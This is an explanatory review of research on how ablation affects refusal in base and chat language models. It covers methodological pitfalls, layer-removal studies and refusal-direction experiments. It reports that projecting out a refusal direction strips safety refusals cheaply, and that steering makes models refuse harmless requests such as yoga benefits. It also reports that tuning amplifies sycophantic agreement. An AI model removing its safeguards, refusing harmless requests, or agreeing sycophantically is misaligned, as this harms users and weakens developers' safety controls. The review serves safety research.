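# Does post-training make aligned behavior more or less fragile when parts of a model are removed?

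## Base models, post-training and what removing a component measures

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Developers build it in two phases. Pretraining adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behavior, until it predicts general text well. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may answer or it may write more questions. Post-training, which is all the training after that, turns the base model into a chat model that follows instructions and declines requests its developers consider harmful. Papers also call a chat model an instruct, instruction-tuned or aligned model. Some papers use "base model" differently. For example, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a chat model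 before the researchers intervene on it.

Many developers publish the weights of their chat models, and anyone who downloads the weights can change them. It therefore matters how well the refusals that post-training adds hold up when parts of the network are removed. Researchers test this by ablation, in which they cancel the contribution of some part of the model and record which behaviors remain. Comparing the effects of the same ablation on a base model and its chat model is a flawed test for refusal, because a base model rarely refuses even before the ablation.

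### The stages of post-training

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues next-token training on example conversations, so the model learns to reproduce the responses in them. Preference optimization trains the model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with the better one labeled. Its best-known form, direct preference optimization (DPO), raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one, while a penalty keeps the model close to a frozen copy of its starting point. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own responses, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

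Developers can train a model to refuse at any of these stages. They can include refusals in the SFT conversations, label refusals as the better response to harmful prompts, or reward them in RL. Developers also combine the stages differently and sometimes skip one, so one experiment cannot settle how post-training in general affects fragility.

### The parts that researchers remove

Nearly all of these models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of typically a few thousand numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. The running vector at each token position is the residual stream, which Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, describe as a shared communication channel: each part reads from it, computes something and adds its output back. In symbols, with z for the residual stream after layer *l*,

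z(*l*) = z(*l* − 1) + a(*l*) + m(*l*),

where a(*l*) is the output of the layer's attention heads and m(*l*) the output of its MLP (multilayer perceptron). After the last layer the model converts z into one score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the logits into probabilities. Because everything arrives by addition, a researcher can take one term out of the sum and let the rest of the computation run.

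Attention heads carry information from one token position to another. *Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) describes some with an unusually clear function. Given "Monday", they raise the score of "Tuesday", and they do the same for months, numbers and letters. The team found such heads in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. But in ordinary text, one of these heads in Pythia-1.4B also helped to complete acronyms and copy earlier words. Removing it would damage all of these abilities at once, and a head involved in refusal may be no more specialized.

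An MLP works on each position separately. Each of its thousands of neurons adds its own fixed vector to the stream, in proportion to how active the neuron is. The five models that Li and Subramani studied have between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP blocks, but between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons.

A direction in activation space is a more abstract component. It is a unit vector r in the residual stream, and the dot product h · r gives the amount of that direction in an activation h. Many heads and neurons can contribute to one direction, so it isn't located in any single one of them. Refusal research relies heavily on the refusal direction, which is the average difference between a model's activations on harmful and harmless requests.

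### Ways of removing, and of adding

Zero ablation sets a component's output to zero. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over many prompts, which removes whatever was specific to the current prompt and keeps the constant part. Resample ablation replaces it with the component's output on another, randomly chosen prompt.

Directional ablation subtracts from an activation its projection on a unit vector:

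h′ = h − (h · r) r.

For example, if a stream has only two dimensions, with h = (2, 1) and r = (0.6, 0.8), the dot product is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, so the operation subtracts (1.2, 1.6) and leaves (0.8, −0.6). The result has no component along r, and the part of h at right angles to r is unchanged. In amplification, the opposite operation, a researcher multiplies a component's output by a factor above one, or adds more of a direction using h′ = h + αr, with α above zero.

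The choice between zero and mean ablation can matter. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, warn that ablation can put a network into internal states that no real input would produce, and that zero ablation distorts the size of the residual stream most. Some of the damage may therefore come from the unusual state and have little to do with the missing component. In practice the two methods often agree. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), removing five heads of Llama-3.1-8B that matter for grade-school mathematics problems lowered the score by 40.6% with zero ablation and 36.3% with mean ablation, a difference well inside the spread between runs.

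### Why a random component of equal size is the needed control

Removing five random heads from the same model reduced performance on the same problems by about 6%. Without this baseline, the 40.6% would be hard to interpret, because removing any five heads may impair a network.

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, ran a careful version of this check on a simple copying task in GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads. Huang picked the five most important heads using half of the examples and tested them on the other half. Removing one of the five lowered the log-probability of the right answer by an average of 0.412 nats (units of the natural logarithm), compared with 0.029 for heads drawn at random and 0.051 for random heads from the same layers. The five heads therefore matter, but the experiment did not clearly show that they matter for copying in particular.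 Their extra effect on copying, compared with an arithmetic task, did not clearly exceed that of random heads (p = 0.078), and the evidence was weaker still in a larger rerun (p = 0.274).

Comparing ablations of equal size can still mislead, because some places in a model are more sensitive than others. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) compared each mean ablation in image classifiers with a control that made a change of the same length at the same place in the residual stream, but with its entries shuffled. In the smallest MambaVision model, the control did practically the same damage as the real ablation, with the difference in accuracy between −0.044 and +0.016 percentage points across all blocks. In another classifier, DeiT-Small, the real ablation was worse by up to 4.2 points. A MambaVision block that looked important was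 therefore mostly just at a sensitive place. These are vision models, so the result does not carry over to refusal, but anyone who ablates a layer of a language model and reports only the drop in performance could make the same mistake.

The usual control for a direction is a random unit vector, which in a space of thousands of dimensions is nearly at right angles to any given direction. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a cosine of about 0 ± 0.02 in the model Qwen3-4B. In that study, adding random directions at increasing strength produced no clear systematic change in how often the model declined to answer, while adding the direction under study changed that rate. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) instead removed a random direction by projecting it out. The behavior under study then appeared in 19 and 23 of 50 cases in two splits, compared with 21 and 23 with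 no intervention.

A random direction is a weaker control for removal than for addition. Adding αr changes the activation h by the same length for any unit vector r, but projecting out r changes it by |h · r|. For a random r in d dimensions, that is typically only about 1/√d of the length of h, or 1/64 when d is 4,096. Projecting out a random direction therefore removes almost nothing and should have little effect on the model. A scrambled perturbation of the kind Kousar and Zia use is a stricter test because it matches the size of the actual change.

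### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

Removal tests necessity. If refusal disappears when a component goes, the model needed that component to refuse, at least on those prompts. Addition tests sufficiency: if adding a direction makes the model refuse a harmless request, the direction is enough to produce refusal. Neither result implies the other. (In work on circuits, meaning sets of parts that jointly carry out a task, sufficiency means that the set still does the task after everything else has gone.)

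Li and Subramani build the random control into their measure of necessity:

necessity = (accuracy without the control set − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the intact model.

The control set is random but has the same number of heads and MLP blocks as the circuit. Most of the circuits passed this test, but they were not very specific to their tasks. At the level of whole heads and MLP blocks, removing a task's own circuit hurt performance on that task only 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points more than removing other tasks' circuits, depending on the method for finding circuits. With individual neurons, the gap was 29.4 or 26.8 points. Large parts of a transformer serve many tasks at once. The six tasks did not include refusal, but these results suggest that removing whole layers or MLP blocks would be an imprecise way to test whether refusal can be separated from general ability.

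### The base model has little refusal to lose

Suppose a researcher removes the same component from a chat model and its base model and gets the following results. The numbers are invented.

| Invented example | Intact | After ablation | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model, refusal of harmful requests | 95% | 40% | 42% |
| Chat model, accuracy on general questions | 70% | 67% | 96% |
| Base model, refusal of harmful requests | 20% | 15% | 75% |

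The damaged chat model still refuses twice as often as the undamaged base model, so anyone worried about harmful answers would prefer it. Comparing 42% with 75% leaves out this difference, so it isn't enough to conclude that post-training made refusal more fragile.

The base model's 75% is also very uncertain. If each figure comes from 100 requests, the fall from 20% to 15% is a difference of five requests. If we also treat the runs as independent, sampling error alone gives a range of about 30% to 100% for the share the base model kept, and about 32% to 52% for the chat model.

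A larger sample would fix that, but there is a more basic problem: the two refusal rates may not measure the same thing. The chat model refuses because it was trained to. The base model's 20% may be continuations that happen to resemble refusals, because its pretraining text contained people declining things. If the researcher chose the component for its role in the chat model's refusals, there is no reason why removing it should affect the base model's. Converting the rates to log-odds, which stretch out both ends of the percentage range, doesn't solve this. The chat model then falls by 3.35 and the base model by 0.35, which makes the contrast look even starker but no more meaningful.

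This floor effect appears in Huang's experiments, where GPT-2 small got 0.0% of the arithmetic problems right, so no ablation could lower its accuracy. Ablation could still change the log-probability of the right answer, which averaged −7.44 nats. A similar graded measure, such as the probability that a model gives to the opening words of a refusal, would make tests on base models somewhat more informative, though it couldn't measure a trained behavior that a base model doesn't have.

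Three comparisons avoid the trap, and they answer different questions.

- **The same ability in the base model and the chat model.** Both can recall facts or do arithmetic, often at similar levels, so a researcher can ablate both and compare the losses directly. This shows whether post-training left the network as a whole more brittle. It says nothing about refusal.
- **An aligned behavior against general ability within one model.** In the invented example the chat model kept 42% of its refusal and 96% of its accuracy under the same ablation. That pattern, an aligned behavior losing much more than general ability does, is selective fragility. Here too the floors need checking. If the general questions are multiple-choice with four options, guessing alone gives 25%, and the share of above-chance accuracy that survives is 42/45, or 93%. In this case the correction changes little.
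- **One behavior across successive training checkpoints.** A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model from some point in training. If the model already refuses 90% of harmful requests after SFT, and still does after DPO and after RL, the three checkpoints start from the same height and a researcher can see whether each stage made refusal easier or harder to remove. The comparison depends on developers publishing the intermediate copies, which few do.

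The within-model comparison is the most practical of these because it needs only one set of weights, but it can't identify why one behavior is more fragile than another. Refusal might be selectively fragile because of how post-training works, or because refusing is simpler than answering questions on fifty subjects and depends on fewer parts. Only comparing checkpoints, or chat models trained in different ways from one base, can separate those explanations.

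### Self-repair

Removing a component often does less damage than its importance would suggest, because later parts of the network compensate for the loss. The argument so far has assumed that the damage reflects the component's importance.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested a language model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers on 1,209 prompts that call for a fact. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts, then measured how much every later layer contributed directly to the logit of the model's preferred answer. For most layers, that logit fell by less than the replaced layer's own direct contribution, because later layers compensated. A later attention layer contributed more, and late MLP layers, which normally lower the leading answer's logit, lowered it less. For middle layers, these reactions together restored about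 70% of the lost logit. The model was trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches units off during training and that had earlier been suggested as the source of such backups.

Rushing and Nanda looked for the same thing in single heads, across several families of models and on general text. They define self-repair as the change in the right token's logit minus the change in the head's direct contribution to it. If a head contributes 0.5 and its removal lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up 0.3. They found partial repair in many heads. The amount varied widely from token to token, and sometimes it overshot, so that removing the head improved the prediction. Perhaps 30% of the effect hardly counts as repair, because it is an arithmetic result of the final normalization step, which rescales the residual stream and boosts the remaining contributions when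 one disappears. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, go further and argue that the compensating parts were already counteracting the removed one before its removal.

A small ablation effect is weak evidence that a component is unimportant, because another component may take over its function when it is removed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) points out that removing such a backup also has little effect until the primary component is gone. Removing components in groups exposes some of this redundancy. In Kousar and Zia's vision models, removing all the blocks of one type did 3.7 to 8.4 times as much damage as the single removals added together.

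Compensation by later layers confounds comparisons between base and chat models. Suppose post-training left an attention head's contribution to some ability unchanged but altered the later layers that compensate when the head is removed. The same ablation would then hurt the two models differently, and a researcher could easily attribute the difference to the head.

### What counts as a refusal

All of these refusal rates depend on the method used to identify refusals. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) lists three common methods: a search for typical refusal phrases, a classifier trained to detect refusals, and a general-purpose language model acting as judge.

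Phrase matching takes little compute and is still in use. *SLDR* (2026), a study of defenses against malicious fine-tuning, classifies a response as a refusal if it contains any of six strings, including "cannot", "sorry", "it is not" and "it's important to". This rule would count a fully cooperative answer that begins "It is not difficult" as a refusal, and would count a refusal that contains none of the strings as compliance.

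How often this goes wrong depends on the model. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) hand-labelled 50 responses from a reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before it answers. Their phrase list correctly identified every compliant response but only 36% of the refusals. A safety classifier correctly identified 84% of the refusals and 88% of the compliant responses. The sample is small and comes from one model, but the gap in detecting refusals is large.

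Ablation can change how a model words its refusals, so a scorer that looks for set phrases may miss a larger fraction of them afterward. Missing the same fraction before and after would do limited harm, because the measured share of refusals kept would be the same. Joad and colleagues found that interventions on different refusal-related directions mainly altered *how* a model refused, from citing a policy to asking for missing context. If removing a component turns "I'm sorry, I can't help" into a vague change of subject, a scorer using a phrase list would count this as a collapse of refusal, while a human reader would see a change of style.

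Judges can follow subtler rules, but researchers have to write those rules. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) counts a soft deflection with no substance as a refusal, along with an on-topic answer that leaves out the harmful specifics. It treats a request for clarification in reply to a vague but harmless prompt as ambiguous. Other researchers could reasonably classify these responses differently, so many studies report the harmful compliance rate, which is the share of harmful requests that the model answers. Papers often call this the attack success rate. It equals 100% minus the refusal rate only if every response either refuses or complies, and heavily damaged models produce a lot of text that does neither.

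A base model may respond to a harmful question with four more questions. Scoring by a list of refusal phrases would count that response as compliant because it contains none of them. A judge who asks whether the user got an answer to act on might well count it as a refusal. The 20% in the invented example could therefore be 2% or 60% for the same model and the same responses, depending on the scoring method.

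## Removing one layer at a time from base and post-trained models

*Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* (Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct comparison of base and post-trained models with one layer removed. The layers that mattered most for mathematics were the same before and after post-training, which suggests that post-training mostly doesn't change which layers support general abilities. The tasks did not include refusal or any other aligned behavior.

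### Most middle layers are dispensable

Earlier work had shown that a model can lose a whole layer with little harm. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) deleted one layer at a time from eight GPT-2 and Pythia models, with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and ran them on ordinary text. In the middle of the network, swapping neighboring layers did less damage than deleting one. Overall, the models kept 72 to 95% of their original top predictions for the next token.

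The first and last layers were exceptions. Without its first layer, every model failed, spreading its probability over a great many tokens. Lad and colleagues think the first layer works as an extension of the embedding, the table that gives each token its starting vector, so the later layers can't process the input properly without it. In some models, swapping the last two layers did about as much damage, though the GPT-2 models' predictions mostly stayed the same.

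They attribute the resilience of the middle layers partly to the residual stream, which still carries the other layers' contributions when one layer is removed. Self-repair may explain some of the remaining resilience.

However, an average over ordinary text can hide the importance of a specialized layer. Few tokens on a typical web page require multiplication to predict, so removing a layer that a model needed only for multiplication could barely change this score.

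### The same critical layers in four versions of a model

Nepal and colleagues looked for such layers in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, and Qwen-2.5-7B, which has 28. They tested each base model along with an instruction-tuned version, a distilled version (trained on the output of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1) and a version trained with RL on problems with checkable answers. The RL versions came straight from the base models, with no instruction tuning in between, so the experiment compares alternative kinds of post-training rather than successive stages of one model.

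In each version, the team set all the attention and MLP weights of a single layer to zero, tested the model, and repeated this for every layer. This makes a(*l*) and m(*l*) zero, so z(*l*) = z(*l* − 1) and the residual stream passes through the layer unchanged. The tests were 1,000 grade-school word problems from the benchmark GSM8K, 500 harder problems from MATH500, and 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA.

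Removing layer 23 from the Qwen models made their accuracy on mathematics collapse. In the Llama models, the large drops came mostly from removing layer 15 or 18. The team calls a layer critical if removing it causes a substantial drop in performance, and puts the loss at 60 to 80% of the original level. The same layers were critical in all four versions, on both mathematics benchmarks, and across the five difficulty levels and seven subject categories of MATH500. Sampling error can't explain drops this large, because with 500 problems it is at most about 4.4 percentage points either way.

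The earliest layers were essential too, as in the older experiments. Ablating layer 1 in the Qwen models or the first two layers in the Llama models left them unable to write coherent text. Qwen still wrote fluently without layer 23, but it made arithmetic errors. One problem asks how many hours a person who reads 8 pages in 20 minutes needs for 120 pages. The intact Qwen base model correctly answers 5. Without layer 23, it still finds the right speed, 0.4 pages a minute, and divides 120 by 0.4, but it gets 2,400 minutes instead of 300 and then wrongly converts that to 30 hours. The Llama base model without layer 15 also uses the right method, but it calculates 20/8 as 4 instead of 2.5. Because both models kept the right method and made arithmetic errors, the critical layers may matter more for arithmetic than for reasoning in general, though two responses can't establish that.

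In the instruct models, the team also zeroed a layer's attention and MLP separately. Both contributed to the damage at Qwen's layer 23 and Llama's layer 15. At Llama's layer 18, almost all of the damage came from the MLP.

To get an idea of what the critical layers do, the team grouped the token vectors at each layer into clusters and compared them with the clusters after the first layer. The measure was normalized mutual information,

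NMI(C, D) = 2 I(C, D) / (H(C) + H(D)),

where I is the information that two clusterings share and H is the entropy of each one. Identical clusterings score 1. On mathematics, the score fell sharply around layers 20 to 25 in Qwen and 13 to 18 in Llama, which is where the critical layers are, and post-training did not change this pattern. The team's conjecture is that the model begins at this point to relate tokens of different kinds, such as numbers and operators. They call the analysis exploratory, and it rests on a single long prompt with 14 problems and their solutions.

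### Why factual recall looks sturdier

On TriviaQA, removing any single layer, except those at either end of the model, reduced performance by at most 10 to 30%, and the pattern was again similar in all four versions of the model. The first version of *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* concluded that factual recall has no critical layers. The abstract of the conference version reports only "relatively smaller drops", which is safer wording because a 30% loss is not negligible.

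The trivia questions also serve as a control. Removing the critical layers made performance on mathematics collapse but not recall, which should have collapsed too if removing these layers simply disrupted the whole network. Something about the mathematics problems must depend on these layers in particular.

Removing a critical layer may hurt GSM8K scores much more than TriviaQA scores because a math word problem takes many correct steps, while a trivia answer may take only one. Suppose the model has a 98% chance of getting each step right after losing an ordinary layer, and a 90% chance after losing a critical one. On a one-step question, it would score 98% or 90%. Over ten steps, it would score 0.98¹⁰, or 82%, with the ordinary layer removed, and 0.90¹⁰, or 35%, with the critical layer removed.

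There is some evidence that the damage from removing layers depends on the form of the answer. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, removed layers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and tested both on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of knowledge and reasoning. When they scored the models by the probability given to each option, only the earliest layers mattered much. When the models had to write out their answers, removing middle and deep layers also hurt substantially. Subject matter can't explain the difference, because the benchmark was the same. The form of the answer would also confound a comparison of how well refusals and long calculations survive layer removal, since a refusal can be a single short sentence.

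### The same layers, but not necessarily the same loss

Nepal and colleagues establish where the critical layers are, but their evidence is much weaker on how much accuracy a model loses when one of those layers is removed. Whether post-training makes a model more fragile depends on the size of that loss. They plot accuracy layer by layer for every version, but report the 60 to 80% loss for the models together, with no separate figures for base and instruct. They also set no numerical threshold for calling a layer critical. A base model that lost 60% of its accuracy without layer 23 and an instruct model that lost 80% would both fit their description, even though the instruct model would keep half as large a share of its original accuracy.

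The Llama base and instruct models are also hard to compare because their prompts differed. The base model received the problem with a short cue to think step by step, while the instruct model received it in chat format with a request to mark the final answer, so any difference in their losses could come from the prompt. The Qwen base and instruct models shared a prompt, so that pair is the cleaner comparison. On trivia, the Llama base model again got the step-by-step cue, while the instruct model was asked to answer directly. The scoring counted a response as correct if the right answer appeared anywhere in it, which probably favors models that write more.

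Other experiments suggest that post-training somewhat changes how much a model loses when a part is removed. Song and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B with a distilled version on GSM8K. Removing one of the most critical layers, which were in the early and middle parts of the network, lowered either model's score by 60 points or more. The distilled model started from a higher score and held up slightly better when deeper layers were removed. The team describes this as distillation spreading reasoning more evenly over the layers, but that is a strong claim to base on a slight difference. Ahmad and colleagues found a shift in the other direction. The same backup components were at work in base and instruct models, but they restored 11 to 27% of what the ablation had destroyed in the base models and only 6 to 11% in the instruct models.

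### One prompt and six models

*Model Medicine* (Jeong, 2026) gives separate figures for base and instruct models, and concludes that instruction tuning can make a model more or less vulnerable, or leave its vulnerability unchanged. The experiment is one of four case studies in the paper, which mostly proposes diagnosing faults in AI models the way physicians diagnose patients.

The experiment used a single prompt, "The capital of France is". In each model, Jeong chose eight attention or MLP blocks and intervened on each in three ways: setting its output to zero, doubling it, or replacing it with its average. That makes 24 interventions per model. The outcome was whether the model's top prediction for the next token changed. (The figure for the Gemma base model comes from an earlier run with ten blocks and 30 interventions.)

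| Model family | Base: top prediction | Base: predictions changed | Instruct: top prediction | Instruct: predictions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | "a" (20.7%) | 0 of 30 | "Paris" (20.2%) | 8 of 24 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | "Paris" (24.4%) | 4 of 24 | "Paris" (69.8%) | 2 of 24 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | "Paris" (45.1%) | 3 of 24 | "Paris" (51.1%) | 3 of 24 |

Jeong explains the three patterns by what each base model could already do. In Gemma, instruction tuning had to build a new pathway for recalling the fact, which was fragile because it was concentrated in a few components. In Llama, tuning strengthened a weak pathway, and in Qwen, the pathway was already strong and barely changed.

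The data are too weak to support this idea, though it is plausible. Even if the 24 interventions were independent trials, a difference between 4 and 2 could easily arise by chance (p = 0.67 on Fisher's exact test). They aren't independent, because they target each of eight blocks three times and all use one prompt.

The Gemma result looks stronger, and on the same generous assumption it would be significant (p < 0.001). But the two Gemma models were predicting different words, and a top prediction changes more easily when the runner-up is close. In the base model, zeroing one MLP block moved the logit by 0.91 and "a" remained the top prediction. In the instruct model, a change of 0.042 was enough to replace "Paris" with another token, so the two were probably almost tied beforehand. The replacements were formatting tokens such as a colon, so the experiment may mostly show that the instruct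 model gave similar probabilities to answering and to starting a formatted list. Jeong's earlier results also conflict with the claim that the instruct model's pathway in layer 22 is new, because tracing information through the Gemma base model had already located knowledge about countries in layers 18, 19 and 22.

Jeong's figures for the first layer are more convincing because the effects are large. Ablating the first MLP block of Llama changed the logit by −17.6 in the base model and −17.4 in the instruct model, and ablating the first attention block of Qwen changed it by −18.3 and −18.1. The base and instruct losses are nearly equal, and the results agree with the other experiments on early layers. Jeong calls these weaknesses architectural and says that training cannot fix them. However, an instruct model starts from its base model's weights, so a weakness that pretraining produced would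 also appear in both.

### Behaviors that post-training adds

The evidence shows only that, in two families of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the layer profiles for mathematics and factual recall looked much the same before and after post-training. This isn't very surprising, because the base models could already do both. Base models rarely refuse requests, so they may have no layer profile for refusal that post-training could preserve.

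Post-training changes some behaviors more than it changes recall. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) studies Llama-3.1-8B, one of the two base models in the layer experiments, and its instruct version. It reports that instruction tuning left the attention heads that retrieve answers essentially untouched but amplified a separate group of heads, which carry an opinion stated in the prompt and so push the model toward agreeing with it. The ten strongest of these heads had an average effect of 0.116 in the instruct model, compared with 0.051 for the same heads in the base model, a change that a test of mathematics or trivia would have missed.

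*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) compares six base models with their instruct versions and finds that post-training also strengthened the refusal signal that MLP layers write into the residual stream in all six pairs. With the usual chat format, the increase was concentrated in late layers. When both models received the same plain text, the signal was still stronger after post-training, but its distribution over the layers was less consistent. Swapping layers between a base model and its fine-tuned version can also locate such changes. In *Represented but misread* (2026), the first sixteen fine-tuned layers were enough to reproduce an effect of fine-tuning on the model's judgments, but the first eight were not.

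A stronger refusal signal could make refusal harder or easier to remove. If many layers contribute to it, removing one may have little effect. If most of it comes from a few late layers, removing those could eliminate refusal while leaving the layers that do arithmetic in place.

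## The refusal direction in base and chat models

Instead of removing a whole layer, researchers can remove only the refusal direction, one dimension out of the thousands in the residual stream. In many chat models this eliminates almost all refusals of harmful requests and barely affects general ability. Post-training doesn't seem to create the direction from nothing, since base models already distinguish harmful from harmless requests along it, and some refuse. But a direction computed from a base model usually has little effect on refusal in the chat model, so post-training must change something about how the model refuses.

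### One direction in 13 chat models

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3), with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They computed each model's refusal direction r as the difference between its average activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. Each layer and token position gives a different r, so the team tested the candidates on separate prompts and kept one per model. They chose the vector whose removal reduced refusal the most, among those that could also induce refusal and whose removal hardly changed the model's predictions on harmless prompts. Removing r therefore had small side effects partly because of how it was selected, although the team also measured side effects later on other tests.

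To test whether refusal depended on r, the team projected r out of the residual stream at every layer and token position. They then gave each model 100 harmful requests in ten categories, including fraud, malware and disinformation. The intact models refused nearly all of them. Removing r lowered the refusal rates, from 95% to 1% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

These rates come from checking responses against a list of twelve refusal phrases, so the team also ran a safety classifier. It rated 97% of Llama-3-8B's responses as safe before the ablation and 15% afterward. The harmful compliance rate after ablation was about 85%, and at least 14% of responses contained neither a refusal phrase nor anything harmful. An ablated Llama-3-70B gave a similar response when asked for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat. It offered to help and then explained that the Earth is round.

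Adding r at a single layer instead made the models refuse harmless instructions. Gemma-7B declined to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that the information could be dangerous. The direction was therefore both necessary and sufficient for refusal on these prompts.

The post-training method made no obvious difference. Seven of the models got their safety training through preference optimization and six through fine-tuning, and the same ablation worked on both groups. This is weak evidence about the methods, because the groups also come from different developers.

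Anyone with the weights can make the change permanent. Projecting r out of every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream is equivalent to projecting it out of the activations, and it requires no further training. Arditi and colleagues put the computing cost at less than $5 for a model with 70 billion parameters. Their results do not cover models trained to keep refusing without the direction.

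### What the removal costs

The figures for Llama-3-8B-Instruct allow a within-model comparison of refusal and general ability:

| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Intact | After ablation | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of harmful requests | 95% | 1% | 1% |
| MMLU (knowledge and reasoning) | 65.8% | 65.0% | 99% |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 75.9% | 74.3% | 98% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 51.7% | 48.3% | 93% |

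This is selective fragility in an extreme form. Correcting MMLU for guessing lowers the share kept only from 99% to 98%.

The results for the other models look similar. Excluding TruthfulQA, benchmark scores fell by less than 1% on average, and most differences were too small to distinguish from noise. Qwen-7B was the main exception. Its scores fell from 48.1% to 41.8% on GSM8K and from 56.8% to 54.8% on MMLU.

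TruthfulQA scores fell in all 13 models, by 1.0 to 5.9 points. The team attributes this to the benchmark's many questions on subjects such as conspiracies and stereotypes, which come close to what a model might refuse. For example, when asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, the intact Llama-3-8B corrected the premise, while the ablated version suggested reasons for a cover-up. The ablation seems to weaken some pushback against false premises along with refusal, and developers presumably want to keep both.

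Subtracting the refusal direction r at one layer suppressed refusal about as well as projecting it out, but it did more damage to the model's other behavior. On Llama-3-8B's own answers to harmless instructions, the average prediction loss per token rose from 0.195 to 0.213 with projection and to 0.441 with subtraction. Projection changes a harmless prompt's activations very little because they contain little of r, while subtraction shifts them outside the range that ordinary prompts produce.

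### Refusal without the direction

The direction looks less essential in a second test, which used 159 harmful requests from the benchmark HarmBench. The team ran each ablated model with and without its default system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's request.

| Ablated model | Harmful compliance with system prompt | Harmful compliance without it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 22.6% | 79.9% |
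| Llama-2-13B | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-2-70B | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen-7B | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen-14B | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen-72B | 78.0% | 79.2% |

Llama 2's system prompt includes an instruction to avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content, while Qwen's contains only the statement that the model is a helpful assistant. Using Llama 2's prompt with the ablated Qwen-7B and Qwen-14B lowered compliance only to 75.5% and 78.0%, so the wording can't be the whole explanation. Across twelve system prompts, compliance varied far more in Llama-2-7B (a standard deviation of 23.3 points) than in Qwen-7B (5.9 points).

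The ablated Llama 2 models could evidently still withhold harmful answers when the system prompt instructed them to. They may have a second mechanism for refusal, or their general ability to follow instructions may be enough. Such a prompt offers little protection for open-weight models, since anyone who runs the weights can leave it out. But the result does mean that r was necessary for refusal only under some conditions.

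All 13 models date from 2024 or earlier. In a November 2026 comparison, refusal was not always harder to remove from newer model generations.

### Does post-training create the direction?

Arditi and colleagues also looked for the refusal direction in base models. They ran four of their chat models and the corresponding base models on harmful and harmless instructions, and measured the cosine similarity between each activation and the chat model's refusal direction. The similarity was high for harmful instructions and low for harmless ones in both the base and chat models. They concluded that the direction exists before post-training, which then trains the model to use it for refusal.

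This comparison involved no intervention on the base models, so it can't show that the direction makes them refuse. A base model might only represent that a text is about something harmful. The team acknowledges this ambiguity even for chat models, where the direction could represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal.

Later experiments did intervene on base models. They covered Qwen1.5-0.5B, Gemma-2-9B and the first LLaMA-7B, with prompts formatted as a conversation between a user and an assistant. On average the base models refused 48% of 100 harmful requests, compared with 90% for their chat models. Adding a refusal direction raised the base models' rate above 88%, whether the direction came from the base model or the chat model. Removing it almost eliminated refusal in the Qwen and Gemma base models, but not in LLaMA. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025)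 started from these experiments.

A refusal rate of 48% is much higher than one would usually expect from a base model, but the rate varies a lot between models. Du and colleagues measured 21% for the Llama-3.1-8B base model, also with a user-and-assistant layout.

They then tested whether a direction from one version of a model controls refusal in another. They compared the Llama-3.1-8B base model with its official instruct version and with a model that other developers made from the same base using only supervised fine-tuning. They measured each refusal rate on 100 harmful prompts.

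| Model | Intact | Own direction removed | SFT model's direction removed | Base model's direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 21% | 17% | not tested | 17% (its own) |
| SFT | 99% | 79% | 79% (its own) | 99% |
| Instruct | 98% | 1% | 36% | 95% |

The base model's refusal direction barely reduced refusal in the instruct model. Adding it on harmless prompts made the instruct model refuse 8% of them, while adding the instruct model's own direction made it refuse all of them. The base direction had a larger effect on the SFT model, raising its refusal rate on harmless prompts to 85%.

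Du and colleagues conclude that refusal directions transfer from chat models to base models but not from base to chat. They tested only base-to-chat transfer themselves and rely on the earlier experiments for chat-to-base transfer. Their results on two other pairs also vary more than their conclusion suggests. Removing the base direction from the Gemma-2-9B chat model lowered refusal only from 98% to 87%. In the Qwen1.5-0.5B chat model, it lowered refusal from 85% to 13%, close to the 4% reached by removing the model's own direction. The team counts Qwen as a failed transfer, but the base direction clearly transferred in some sense, since removing it eliminated most refusals.

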